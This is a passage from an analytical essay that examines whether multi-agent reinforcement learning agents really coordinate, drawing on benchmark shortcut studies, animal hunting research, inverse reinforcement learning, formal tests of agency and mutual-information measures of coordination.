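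A success rate of 91% on random layouts therefore rules out the nearest-landmark policy but not the fixed-index policy. It would also rule out the nearest-landmark policy if the landmarks were fixed, because the ceiling on that policy's success rate applies to each layout separately. The ceiling requires only that agents start at random positions, and Kamthan's remark that many failures were due to initial positioning suggests that the starting points varied.

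The argument also applies to rules other than choosing the closest landmark. Suppose three agents follow the same rule and can't observe one another. For a given layout, each chooses among the three landmarks with the same probabilities q1, q2 and q3, independently of the others. They succeed with probability 6·q1·q2·q3, which again can't exceed 22%. A team that does much better must have agents that follow different rules, agents that respond to one another, or both.

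Fixing only one agent's role isn't enough to explain Kamthan's 91% success rate. If agent one always goes to landmark one, and the other two agents each go to the closer of the remaining landmarks, those two choose different landmarks with probability 2w(1 − w), where w is the share of the square closer to landmark two than to landmark three. This probability is at most one half. To reach 91% without responding to teammates, each agent would have to go to its own landmark about 97% of the time, since 0.97³ is about 0.91. The success rate is therefore evidence of either nearly rigid roles or some response to teammates, but it doesn't show which.

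### Five tests that would separate the policies

The table gives predictions of how often each team would cover all three landmarks if a researcher trained it, froze its weights and then made one change. Without any change, every team except the nearest-landmark team should almost always succeed. All the teams face random layouts except the fixed-place team, which needs the landmarks to stay in the same places.

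| Policy | Redraw the landmarks | Shuffle their order | Hide teammates | Replace a teammate with a copy of oneself | Park a teammate on a landmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-place | Fails: agents go to the old spots | No change: agents ignore the list | No change: agents never used this input | Fails: two agents go to one spot | One success in three, when the teammate is on its own landmark |
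| Fixed-index | No change: the slots still hold three different landmarks | Falls to 22%: different slots may hold the same landmark | No change: agents never used this input | Fails: two agents choose the same slot | One success in three, when the teammate is on its own landmark |
| Nearest-landmark | At most 22%, as before: redrawing doesn't stop agents choosing the same landmark | No change: distance doesn't depend on order | No change: agents never used this input | No change: all agents already follow one rule | At most 22%: the others may choose the occupied landmark |
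| Yielding | No change: agents use current distances | No change: distance doesn't depend on order | At most 22%: agents now choose independently | No change: all agents already follow one rule | No change: the others leave the occupied landmark alone |
| Partner-predicting | No change if teammates' habits carry over to new layouts | Falls if teammates choose by slot, because the agent no longer knows which landmark they will choose | Falls if predictions use teammates' positions | Falls: the agent expects the old teammate's habits | Falls if the agent expects the teammate to leave for its usual landmark |

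The researcher has to shuffle the landmark order separately for each agent, once per episode. If all the agents received the same new order, fixed-index agents would still choose three different landmarks. With separate orders, there are 27 equally likely combinations of choices, and the agents go to three different landmarks in only six of them, or 22% again.

If the agents trained on random layouts, shuffling also avoids giving any agent an unfamiliar observation. The program chooses all three landmark positions in the same way, so an observation with slots one and two exchanged was just as likely during training. Only the relation between different agents' lists is new, so a drop in success can't be due to strange inputs.

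Giving each agent teammate positions from another episode is a better way to hide its teammates than setting their relative positions to zero, which would make both teammates appear to be exactly where the agent is. A parked teammate is difficult for an agent that predicts what its teammates will do because, without memory or teammates' velocities, the agent can't tell whether the teammate has stopped for good or is passing through.

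No single test is conclusive. For example, agent one might always take the leftmost landmark, agent two the middle one and agent three the rightmost. These agents also ignore their teammates and follow a convention, but they would pass the shuffling test because their convention doesn't use the slots. Replacing agent two with a copy of agent one would reveal the convention, since both would go to the leftmost landmark.

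Kamthan reports none of these tests. His planned experiments with moving landmarks correspond to the first column, where only the fixed-place policy would newly fail. He mentions "unstable landmark switching under uncertainty" among his agents' weaknesses, and a pure fixed-index agent never switches. Perhaps his agents have usual landmarks but depart from them in some situations, such as when a teammate is already there. Such a mixed policy would give intermediate results. For example, if shuffling reduced success from 91% to 60%, the team would depend heavily, but not completely, on slot order.

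### Teams that succeed with little or no information

Researchers have found comparable shortcuts in much more complicated tasks. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a set of 14 battles in which each learning agent controls one army unit against the game's built-in AI. In 2022, it was perhaps the most popular test of cooperative MARL. That year, in *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues tested how much the agents needed to observe by training "open-loop" policies, which received only the time step and the agent's own identity number, and comparing them with policies that received the usual observations.

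If a battle always starts in the same way and the same actions always have the same consequences, the agents' actions determine everything that happens. At least one optimal joint policy is then a fixed sequence of actions for each agent, which the agents can carry out without using any observations.

Overall, the open-loop policies did considerably worse than the fully informed ones, but the gap varied a lot between battles. With the MAPPO training method, they matched the fully informed policies in several battles, including 2s3z and 3s5z. In others they fell well behind but still won often. Ellis and colleagues found only four battles in which open-loop policies couldn't learn to play well with either MAPPO or a second method, QMIX.

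In one of his comparisons, Kamthan credits QMIX with strong coordination in StarCraft, citing win rates of 99% on 2s3z and 97% on 3s5z. These are two of the battles in which agents trained with MAPPO needed no observations. QMIX's agents may have used their observations, but the win rates can't show that they did.

Ellis and colleagues also tested how well the time step alone predicts QMIX's estimates of the team's future reward. For most of an episode, the typical error was only 5–10% of the average estimate. They conclude that the observations contribute little to the estimates. This evidence is less direct than the results from the open-loop policies, because a team could respond to different situations with different actions and still have the same expected reward in all of them.

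The remedy was SMACv2, a new version of the benchmark that randomises unit types and starting positions for each battle. Open-loop policies can't learn it. Cooperative navigation already has random starting positions, so a fixed sequence of actions fails there too. But random starts only force agents to observe something. A fixed-index agent has to observe its own landmark but can still ignore the other agents.

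Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, removed even the time step. They designed a four-agent game in which each agent chooses an action and predicts the others' actions. All four receive the same reward, based on how accurate the predictions are. Each agent normally observes its two neighbours' previous actions, so the game appears to require agents to model one another.

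Agents that could observe their neighbours scored 9.97 with memory and 9.59 without. "Blind" agents, which received no observations, scored 8.94 with memory and 9.23 without. They did this by settling on particular patterns of action, which made everyone easy to predict. The agents that could observe their neighbours seem to have done much the same, since their actions depended only weakly on their observations.

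Tessera and colleagues then replaced two of the four agents with scripted ones. Scores fell to between 4.0 and 4.8 for every type of agent, and agents that could observe their new partners did not clearly do better than blind ones. They should have done better if they had been using their observations to predict what their partners would do.

They also trained new agents alongside two scripted partners from the start. Each partner repeated one action for several steps, then moved to the next, and began each episode at a random point in its cycle, so agents could not anticipate it by following a fixed convention. Agents with memory learned to predict these partners, agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. The networks could therefore learn to use their observations, but did not need to in the original game. Tessera and colleagues conclude that the problem is the design of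 the tasks, not the learning method. On that view, the constant landmark order is a flaw in cooperative navigation, and shuffling it separately for each agent during training would remove the fixed-index shortcut.

Tessera and colleagues' memoryless agents closely resemble Kamthan's. Both sets of agents have separate networks with 128 hidden units and were trained with the same discount, limit on policy changes and bonus for randomness. However, Kamthan's critics pool the agents' observations, and Tessera and colleagues leave centralised critics to future work. Their game also rewards predictability directly, which makes agents unusually likely to adopt conventions. Their result shows that agents of this kind can ignore their teammates in a task that seems to depend on them, but not how often they do so in other tasks.

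Results on established benchmarks were mixed. In MABrax, where agents control different parts of one simulated robot's body, blind agents still made some progress in several versions of the task. In the card game Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards except their own, the trained agents relied heavily on their observations. A statistical measure of the dependence between observation and action reached 69% of its possible maximum in Hanabi, compared with 22% in a faster version of SMACv2, a StarCraft benchmark. Random starting positions had made observations necessary in StarCraft, though apparently not as necessary as Hanabi's rules make them.

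### Hunting with simple rules

Biologists face the same problem when they watch animals hunt in groups. Lions and chimpanzees sometimes divide into chasers and blockers, and researchers have often taken this as a sign of advanced cognition, including an understanding of what other hunters have in mind. Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, tested whether such roles could arise without advanced cognition. They modified a task from the same family of particle worlds as cooperative navigation. They then trained one, two or three predators to catch a prey that was also learning. Each predator learned separately and chose its actions from current positions and velocities.

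The interesting cases were those in which the predators accelerated only 80% as strongly as the prey. A single predator rarely succeeded. Tsutsui and colleagues compared larger groups with a baseline in which predators hunt independently:

H_n = 1 − (1 − H_1)^n

Here H_1 is the success rate of one predator and H_n is the predicted rate for n independent predators. For example, if one predator succeeded 20% of the time, three would succeed about 49% of the time. The trained groups did much better than this baseline in every condition except the one where two predators each earned a reward only for their own captures.

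When two predators shared the reward, one chased the prey while the other stayed in a few places and blocked its escape. The map of where the chaser spent its time had a correlation of 0.65 with the prey's map, while the blocker's map had a correlation of 0.01. When each predator was rewarded only for its own captures, both chased the prey, and their maps had correlations of 0.83 and 0.78 with the prey's.

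However, beating the independent baseline doesn't show that predators have a common goal. Groups of three did about equally well whether or not they shared the reward. Even predators that didn't share it sometimes blocked the prey's escape, helped by the edges of the arena and the other predators' pursuit.

Tsutsui and colleagues also wrote rules by hand for a pair of predators. Each predator first checks whether it or its partner is closer to the prey. If its partner is closer, it checks whether a distance is below 0.4 and then chooses a manoeuvre, such as chasing or lying in ambush. These scripted predators behaved much like the trained ones. The rules combine elements of two candidate policies for the landmark task, since checking who is closer resembles yielding, and giving the predators different sets of manoeuvres resembles fixed roles. The match is less impressive because the researchers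 took the ambush points from the trained predators' behaviour, but it still shows that agents can produce this division of labour without predicting one another's intentions.

Even simpler rules can reproduce the broad pattern of a wolf hunt. *Wolf-Pack (Canis lupus) Hunting Strategies Emerge From Simple Rules in Computational Simulations* (Muro, Escobedo and colleagues, 2011) gave each simulated wolf two rules: approach the prey to a minimum safe distance and, once close enough, move away from other wolves. The pack tracked, pursued and surrounded the prey. A news report on the work, *Wolf hunting strategy follows simple rules* (2011), concluded that the old assumption that packs need communication to hunt "appear[s] to be wrong". If that refers to real wolves, it goes too far. The simulation shows that the pattern can arise without communication, but real wolves might still communicate.

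Similarly, a fixed-index policy that matches Kamthan's success rate on the landmark task shows only that his evidence doesn't establish whether his agents respond to teammates. The agents may not use a fixed-index policy themselves.

An earlier study had reported that dwarf lionfish hunt together and take turns to strike. Sarhan and Bshary (2023) looked for this behaviour in a related species in *No evidence that lionfish Pterois miles coordinate and reciprocate during hunts*. When they gave pairs of fish a choice of three prey containers, the two fish did not gather at the same one. Making prey accessible at two corners in turn produced some alternation, but each fish tended to monopolise one corner. The apparent turn-taking came from the order in which the prey became available, and the fish behaved much like agents with a fixed-place policy.

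### Can a simple mechanism count as coordination?

Someone could accept all of this and still say that these teams coordinate. Tsutsui and colleagues call their predators' behaviour collaboration because the predators take on different and complementary roles, a definition that doesn't specify how they do it. *Group size, individual role differentiation and effectiveness of cooperation* (Escobedo, Muro and colleagues, 2014) likewise describes simulated wolves as cooperating, although the wolves are particles moved by attractive and repulsive forces, and no force draws one wolf towards another. People also coordinate by convention. Drivers who all keep to the right avoid head-on collisions without guessing what each oncoming driver intends.

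The reply is right that a simple mechanism can produce coordination. Yielding is a simple rule, and a team that follows it adjusts to where its members are, so it would have property (b) of coordination logic, actions that respond to teammates. "Coordination logic" would be a fair description of that rule. A fixed-index team has only property (a), actions that fit together. It divides up the landmarks successfully, so "coordination" is a reasonable word for the result, but no agent contains anything about dividing up work.

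This would matter for the delivery drones Kamthan has in mind. If one drone broke down and the operator loaded a spare with a copy of another drone's network, a yielding fleet would still deliver to every address. In a fixed-index fleet, two drones would fly to the same address on every run, and one address would get no delivery.

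## What theory says can be inferred from behaviour

Different policies can produce the same success rate. Even if a researcher knew exactly which policy an agent follows, many goals would still fit it.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the formal study of this problem. It starts with a policy and looks for reward functions that would explain it.

### Three rewards for one path

Suppose an agent moves along a corridor of five squares, numbered 0 to 4, with a landmark on square 3. It starts on square 0, moves right three times and then stays on square 3 permanently. At least three reward functions make this behaviour optimal.

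- The *landmark reward* pays 1 point for every step that ends on the landmark.
- The *place reward* pays 1 point for every step that ends on square 3, wherever the landmark is.
- The *progress reward* pays the same as the landmark reward, plus γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Here s is the square before the step, s′ is the square after it, and Φ is minus the distance to the landmark.

With a discount γ of 0.99, the progress reward gives 0.99 × (−2) + 3 = 1.02 points for the first step to the right and deducts 0.97 points for stepping back. The best route is still the same as under the landmark reward, because every route from square 0 gains the same 3 points. When the discounted rewards are added up, the Φ of every square along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the starting square's contribution is left. This kind of change to a reward is called potential shaping.

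The landmark reward and the progress reward always favour the same behaviour, so the difference between them is harmless. But if someone moves the landmark to square 1, the landmark reward favours going there, while the place reward still favours going to square 3. The original path does not show whether the landmark reward or the place reward fits the agent better.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how much ambiguity remains when an observer has unlimited data. They note that Ng and Russell, among others, had described part of it in 2000. Suppose the agent is optimal and sometimes takes every action that is tied for best. A second reward R₂ then fits its policy as well as the true reward if and only if there is some function Ψ such that, for every state s and action a,

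E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γ·Ψ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for the optimal actions and no others. Ψ(s) acts as the value of being in state s. One can choose these values freely, then set the rewards so that the agent's actual choices just reach them and all other choices fall short by any amount. If the observer can't assume that the agent uses all the tied actions, even a reward of zero everywhere fits, because every policy is then equally good.

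An observer who sees only the agent's paths can infer even less about its reward. In states the agent never visits, the reward can take almost any value, as long as it doesn't make going there more attractive than what the agent does. If Kamthan's landmarks never moved, every layout with a landmark somewhere else is an unvisited state.

Skalse and colleagues also proved that a reward inferred in one environment may be useless in another. In the corridor, moving right from square 2 always leads to square 3, so a reward function can assign any number to moving right from square 2 and ending on square 4 and still fit the agent's behaviour. If the floor becomes icy and the agent sometimes slides to square 4, that number affects the expected reward of moving right. Whenever a change in the environment alters the likely results of an action, we can pick any expected reward for that action and find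 a reward function that produces it while fitting the old behaviour perfectly. The proof relies on rewards that depend on where a step ends, and simpler kinds of reward allow less of this freedom.

### Goals and competence trade off

The discussion so far has covered optimal agents, but Kamthan's agents fail in 9% of episodes and often take an action other than their most likely one. Inferring a goal from imperfect behaviour requires an assumption about the agent's mistakes.

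Boltzmann rationality is a common model of how an imperfect agent chooses. It makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β·A), where A is the action's long-run value minus that of the best available action, and β measures how reliably the agent chooses well. The agent makes large mistakes less often than small ones, so the frequency of a mistake indicates how much value it loses, and an imperfect agent can reveal more about its reward than a perfect one. As *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out, only two kinds of ambiguity about the reward remain: potential shaping, and changes to the rewards for an action's different outcomes that leave its average reward the same.

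However, this works only if the observer knows β. Doubling every reward and halving β gives exactly the same action probabilities. In a more extreme case, an agent that does as badly as possible on one reward behaves just like an agent that does as well as possible on the negative of that reward. No amount of behaviour can distinguish these two agents, so the observer has to bring in an assumption from elsewhere.

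The same difficulty affects Kamthan's failed episodes, in which two agents competed for one landmark, because the assumed goal determines which actions count as mistakes. Competing was a mistake if each agent's goal was to have all three landmarks covered, but sensible if its goal was to reach that particular landmark. The Boltzmann assumption is also doubtful here, because Kamthan's training program gave extra reward for randomness. This might lead an agent to take the wrong action even where the mistake is serious.

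### What more environments reveal

An observer who can choose the environments can infer more about the reward. Moving the landmark to square 1 separates the landmark reward from the place reward, and further changes could rule out other candidates.

Amin and Singh (2016) showed that experiments of this kind can, in principle, identify an agent's goal. According to Arghal and colleagues, this result assumes that the agent observes everything relevant, chooses optimally, and generalises perfectly to each new environment. It also assumes that the observer can design environments and watch the agent in them.

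Kamthan could easily satisfy the last condition, since his environment is a short program. Perfect generalisation is much harder to defend. Suppose his landmarks never moved during training, and an agent still went to a landmark's old place after it was moved. This might be a habit, formed because training never required the network to use its landmark inputs. An observer who assumed perfect generalisation would mistake the habit for a preference and conclude that the agent's goal was to reach the old place.

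### When competence implies a model of the world

Another positive result comes from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), which proved that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, an observer can recover a model of the environment from its policy alone. This could matter for claims about coordination because, once training has stopped, an agent's teammates are part of its environment, and a model of that environment would have to cover how they behave.

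The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states, in which the agent observes everything, can get from any state to any other, and faces probabilities that don't change over time. The agent receives a goal as an input. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent must succeed with a probability of at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the observer can then estimate it with an error of at most

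√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P = 0.5 and the agent always performs optimally (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51 and at most 0.01 when n is 5,001. An agent that can handle long sequences of sub-goals must therefore have an accurate model, even if it fails fairly often.

The proof works by giving the agent choices between incompatible goals. For instance, an observer could ask an agent on an icy floor either to slip at least k times in 50 attempts or to slip fewer than k times, and to signal its choice with its first action. A competent agent picks whichever is more likely, so the observer can estimate how slippery the floor is from the value of k at which the agent changes its choice. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues found that the method still worked reasonably well for agents that failed completely at some goals. The average error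 fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

Kamthan's agents don't meet the theorem's conditions. Their networks have no input for a goal, so nobody can ask them to visit two landmarks in turn or to choose between two tasks. Even if the landmark positions are treated as goals, since moving a landmark may change where an agent goes, each goal would contain only one sub-goal. With n = 1, the formula divides by zero and puts no limit on the error. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent's goals concern only the next step, it may be impossible to infer anything about the environment's probabilities from its policy.

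The fixed-index policy shows why the range of goals matters. It succeeds without using any information about teammates, so an observer couldn't recover a model of teammates from the policy.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that don't observe everything, act partly at random, or have a narrower range of abilities. This removes two other obstacles to applying the theorem to Kamthan's agents, which act partly at random and can't observe their teammates' velocities. But the recovered model is less accurate when the agent acts at random, and the approach still depends on setting the agent a variety of tasks.

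Even for an agent that qualifies, the theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model. As Richens and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. A team of such agents might therefore lack coordination logic in sense (c), prediction.

Richens and colleagues also warn against inferring from the "good regulator theorem" (Conant and Ashby, 1970) that anything able to control a system must be a model of that system. They say the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. Such a policy might take the same action in every state, which would make it a very poor model.

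### Three formal tests of agency

These results assume that it makes sense to describe the system as having goals. Three groups of researchers have proposed formal tests of this assumption, influenced by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He argued that attributing goals to a system is justified when it helps to predict the system's behaviour.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a system's actions. A "device" follows a direct rule from inputs to outputs. An "agent" has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it. Let M_d be the probability of the observed actions averaged over many possible devices, and M_g the probability averaged over many possible goals. If both explanations start out equally likely,

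P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

In the paper's example, an object moves on a grid, and its goal could be any of four coloured balloons. A device reacts only to the kind of square in front of it and to its own last move, which gives 24 situations and about 10¹⁴ possible deterministic rules. Suppose the object moves ten squares in a straight line towards one balloon, through empty squares, with the other balloons in other directions. Under the paper's formulas, M_g is about 1/4 × 1/11, or 0.023. The 1/4 is the prior probability of that goal, and the 1/11 comes from averaging over all error rates. M_d is about 0.0035, so the probability that the object is an agent is about 87%.

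That probability seems high for something that just kept going. The rule "if the way is clear, repeat the last move" explains the path perfectly, but it has little effect on the result because the calculation gives equal weight to every way of responding to a clear path. An observer who expected many objects to keep going would calculate a different probability. Orseau and colleagues accept this and describe the probability as subjective.

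They also discuss the thermostat, which Dennett regarded as a borderline case. "If it's too cold, start heating" is about as simple a description as "keep the temperature near the setting". Similarly, for a fixed-index policy, "move along the vector in slot two" is about as simple as "get to landmark two". But a system doesn't have to plan or remember to count as an agent on this test. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is purely reactive, yet "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. So lack of memory alone doesn't make Kamthan's networks fail the test.

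Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent by what it would do if its actions had different effects. Their example is a mouse that chooses to go left or right on ice. It moves in the chosen direction with probability p = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

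pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.70

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. If someone moves the cheese so that q is 0.1, or changes the ice so that p is 0.25, the numbers swap and left becomes the better choice. The mouse's decision rule is some function f(p, q). It counts as an agent if f changes with p or q once the mouse has had a chance to learn about the change.

A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues think Orseau's test could wrongly classify the rock as an agent, because the test is based only on what a system actually does.

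Most trained policies fail Kenton's test too. If someone swapped the effects of "left" and "right" in cooperative navigation, an agent controlled by one of Kamthan's frozen networks would keep taking the old actions and move away from its landmark. The network receives the agent's velocity but has no record of which action produced it, so it couldn't detect the swap. Moving a landmark changes the agent's actions because the landmark's position is one of the network's inputs, but the policy stays the same.

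If Kamthan trained a new network with the swapped controls, the network would learn to choose the opposite actions. The training process and the policy together therefore adapt, and Kenton and colleagues classify that larger system as the agent. They stress that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Their definition conflicts with Kamthan's claim that the goal is inside the trained agents. A defender of Kamthan's claim could reply that the definition is too strict for a finished system, but would then need another reason to say that the frozen network has the goal.

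MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a score. They choose a candidate utility function U, which assigns a value to each outcome, and work out how an agent would act if it pursued U with a given reliability β. This predicted policy, π_β, is as random as it can be while still achieving its level of utility. They then check how much better it predicts the actual policy π than uniform guessing does:

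score = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( log π_β(a|s) − log(1/N) ) ]

N is the number of available actions, and the sum runs over all decisions. In the paper's example, a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. With the best β, the predicted rate is also 80%, and the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

The maximum score depends on how many actions the agent can choose from. With five actions, it is ln 5, or about 1.61, per step. No prediction can remove randomness in the policy, so the average entropy of 0.406 that Kamthan reports would lower the maximum to about 1.20. This maximum is the same for every candidate goal, so the entropy figure isn't evidence for one goal over another.

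A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the test allows a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues defend this score by arguing that such consistent failure is no accident, although they note that one could make the score negative instead.

The score also depends heavily on which outcomes the researcher considers. MacDermott and colleagues studied agents that crossed a windy 4-by-10 grid to a goal while avoiding a cliff. When the researchers enlarged the goal area, an optimal agent's score for the true reward fell, because more policies could do well by luck. But when they searched over other utility functions, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest part of the goal area, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than the true reward did.

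In cooperative navigation, the measure might not clearly distinguish the goal of reaching landmark two from the goal of having all three landmarks covered, a distinction that is important to Kamthan's claim. If two teammates always take landmarks one and three, both goals lead the agent to landmark two. Randomising the layout doesn't change this, because the teammates go to the same landmarks wherever those are. With the usual teammates, the utility functions for the two goals would probably get similar scores.

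### Is there an objective measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard direct much of their criticism at MacDermott's measure. Their central argument starts from Dennett's view that attributing a goal is justified whenever it helps prediction. If so, several attributions can be justified at once, because each may predict well in its own context. They conclude that a measure based on this view can't be said to detect a property that the system has independently of the observer.

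There are also several practical difficulties. In one example, a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes, so random movement looks the same as perfect pursuit of the black hole. Whether the mouse affects its own utility depends on how the researcher describes the situation.

In another example, two mice each choose a direction while taking account of the other's choice. A causal diagram of this contains a loop, and methods for resolving such loops become impractical as the number of possible decisions grows. This is a serious problem for agents that reason about each other, but less serious for Kamthan's agents, because once their networks are frozen, each agent's action depends only on the current observation. A researcher studying one agent can therefore treat the other two as part of its environment.

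Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to read goals directly from weights. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its raw weights. The classifier did no better than chance, which they attribute to the many ways networks can implement the same goal. However, swapping two hidden units and their connections in a network like Kamthan's changes the list of weights without changing what the network does, and that alone could make a classifier fail. The experiment also didn't examine the networks' activity while they were working.

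Their argument does show that we can't say how goal-directed a system is until someone specifies the outcomes, the candidate goals and the model of behaviour. After that, everyone who uses the same specification will get the same answer, such as 0.19 for the mouse. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful in practice if researchers make the assumptions prominent and use the measures in suitable settings.

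### Predicting what happens after a change

Attributing a goal to an agent is most useful if it helps predict what the agent will do in new situations. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies how well an observer can make such predictions using only data from the original situation. The paper makes generous assumptions: the AI system has an internal causal model, the model correctly predicts the effects of the system's decisions in training, and the system chooses the best decision according to that model.

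In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. In training, treatment A works for 60% of patients and treatment B for 40%, and the outcome is also related to blood pressure. The AI then has to treat patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. One causal model consistent with all the training data implies that treatment A will work for 80% of these patients and treatment B for 20%. Another model, also consistent with the data, implies 40% for A and 80% for B. An observer can't tell which model the AI has, so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

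The training data still shows that the AI's expected advantage for treatment A lies between −0.4 and +0.8, a slightly narrower range than the −1 to +1 possible without any data. If the AI pursues a proxy that agrees with the measured outcome in at least 90% of successful cases, the range widens to between −0.64 and +0.82. The data gives no information if the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to the measured outcome, or if the AI knows that part of its environment has changed but not how. Bellot and colleagues proved that in the second case no decision can be ruled out, however much training behaviour the observer has seen.

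These limits apply to observers who can only watch. Kamthan has the networks and the simulator, so he can run his agents on a new layout or with a new partner instead of having to predict what they would do. MacDermott and colleagues suggest using such changes to separate true goals from spurious ones, which predict behaviour only under the original conditions. Later experiments have to establish how often training produces agents with the wrong goal.

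Kamthan could test whether the agent's goal is landmark two or full coverage by parking the teammate that usually takes landmark one on landmark two, and leaving the other teammate to take landmark three. The agent should still go to landmark two if that is its goal, but should go to landmark one if its goal is full coverage. If each hypothesis assigns a 90% probability to the landmark it predicts and 5% to each of the others, every episode in which the agent goes to landmark two multiplies the odds in favour of landmark two being its goal by 0.90/0.05, or 18, and two such episodes multiply them by 324.

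This answers part of Rajcic and Søgaard's objection, because the two goals now predict different behaviour and the agent's choice favours one of them. But the trade-off between goals and competence remains. An agent with the goal of full coverage might also go to landmark two if it expected the parked teammate to leave, as that teammate always did in training. The 324 would then be evidence against the agent having both that goal and a correct expectation about the teammate, and Kamthan would need a different test to find out which was missing.

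## Statistical measures of coordination between agents

A researcher can study coordination without first deciding what any agent's goal is, by measuring how well one agent's behaviour predicts another's. The usual measure is mutual information. For two quantities X and Y, it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]

with the sum running over all pairs of values. The result, in bits, is the average amount by which learning X reduces our uncertainty about Y. It is zero only if X and Y are independent. Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), is the amount by which X still reduces our uncertainty about Y when we already know Z.

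### Three ways to cover two landmarks

Suppose two agents have to cover a left landmark and a right landmark, and both can see a lamp that shows red or green at random. Each of the following teams covers both landmarks in every episode.

- With *fixed roles*, the first agent always goes left and the second always goes right.
- With a *shared cue*, the first agent goes left and the second goes right when the lamp is red, and they swap when it is green.
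- With a *reaction*, the first agent ignores the lamp and picks a side at random. The second agent waits to see which way the first one moves, then goes the other way.

With fixed roles, only one pair of choices occurs, so every probability in the formula is 1 and the mutual information is 0. In the other two teams, "left, right" and "right, left" each occur half the time. Each pair contributes ½ × log₂(0.5/0.25), or half a bit, so the mutual information is 1 bit.

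| Team | Bits between the two choices | Bits left when we know the lamp's colour | Bits left when we know everything the second agent observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed roles | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared cue | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reaction | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Agents can therefore achieve perfect coverage with no mutual information between their choices. Their choices can also share a full bit of mutual information even if the agents ignore each other, because the lamp is a common cause of both choices. Conditioning on the lamp removes this dependence.

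The second agent's observations include the first agent's move, so once we know those observations, the second agent's choice is certain and the first agent's choice adds no information about it. The same reaction can therefore count as one bit of information or zero, depending on what the researcher conditions on.

Kamthan could make a similar calculation from his logs by recording the index in the landmark list of each agent's final landmark. A fixed-index team would score 0 bits. A yielding team on random layouts should use all six pairings equally often, so learning agent one's landmark would narrow agent two's from three possibilities to two. That team would score log₂ 3 − log₂ 2, or about 0.585 bits. A score near zero on random layouts would be good evidence of fixed roles. A score of 0.585 would not show that the agents respond to each other, because agents that always take the leftmost,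 middle and rightmost landmarks would get it too. Their choices would be linked through the layout, as in the lamp example.

### An audit of 37 scenarios

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) applied measures of this kind to 37 scenarios from popular benchmarks in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*. A Dec-POMDP (decentralised partially observable Markov decision process) is the standard mathematical model of a team whose members each observe only part of the situation. To act optimally in one, agents must in principle use their history to infer what they can't observe, including what their teammates are likely to do. The researchers tested whether successful agents actually do this.

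The researchers trained agents with independent critics (IPPO) and with a centralised one (MAPPO). They trained each kind with and without memory, ten times per scenario, and gave every agent its own network. Their first test compares average returns between matched training runs:

Δ = J(with memory) − J(without memory)

The other tests use conditional mutual information. Below, O is an agent's current observation, A is its action, and H is its past. The researchers approximate H with the contents of the network's memory or, for agents without memory, with a window of recent steps.

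- *History use* is I(H_i ; A_i | O_i), the extra help that an agent's past gives in predicting its action when we know its current observation.
- *Private information flow* is I(H_i, O_i ; A_j | H_j, O_j), the extra help that agent i's past and current observation give in predicting agent j's action when we know agent j's own.
- *Same-moment coupling* is I(A_i ; A_j | O_i, O_j), the dependence between two simultaneous actions that the agents' current observations don't explain.
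- *Influence over time* is the average over all steps t of I(H_i ; A_j | H_j), where both pasts stop at step t − 1 and the action is at step t.

Tessera and colleagues divide each measure by the uncertainty that remains about the action after conditioning, so that it runs from 0 to 1. They then shuffle each agent's actions within each episode and recalculate the measures. They count a property as present if the real value exceeds the average shuffled value for any agent under any training set-up. For memory, they also require a statistically significant gain in returns.

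| Benchmark | Memory improves returns | Private information flow | Same-moment coupling | Influence over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle worlds (including cooperative navigation) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| StarCraft-style battles, original maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| StarCraft-style battles, randomised maps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MABrax (robot control) | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
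| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
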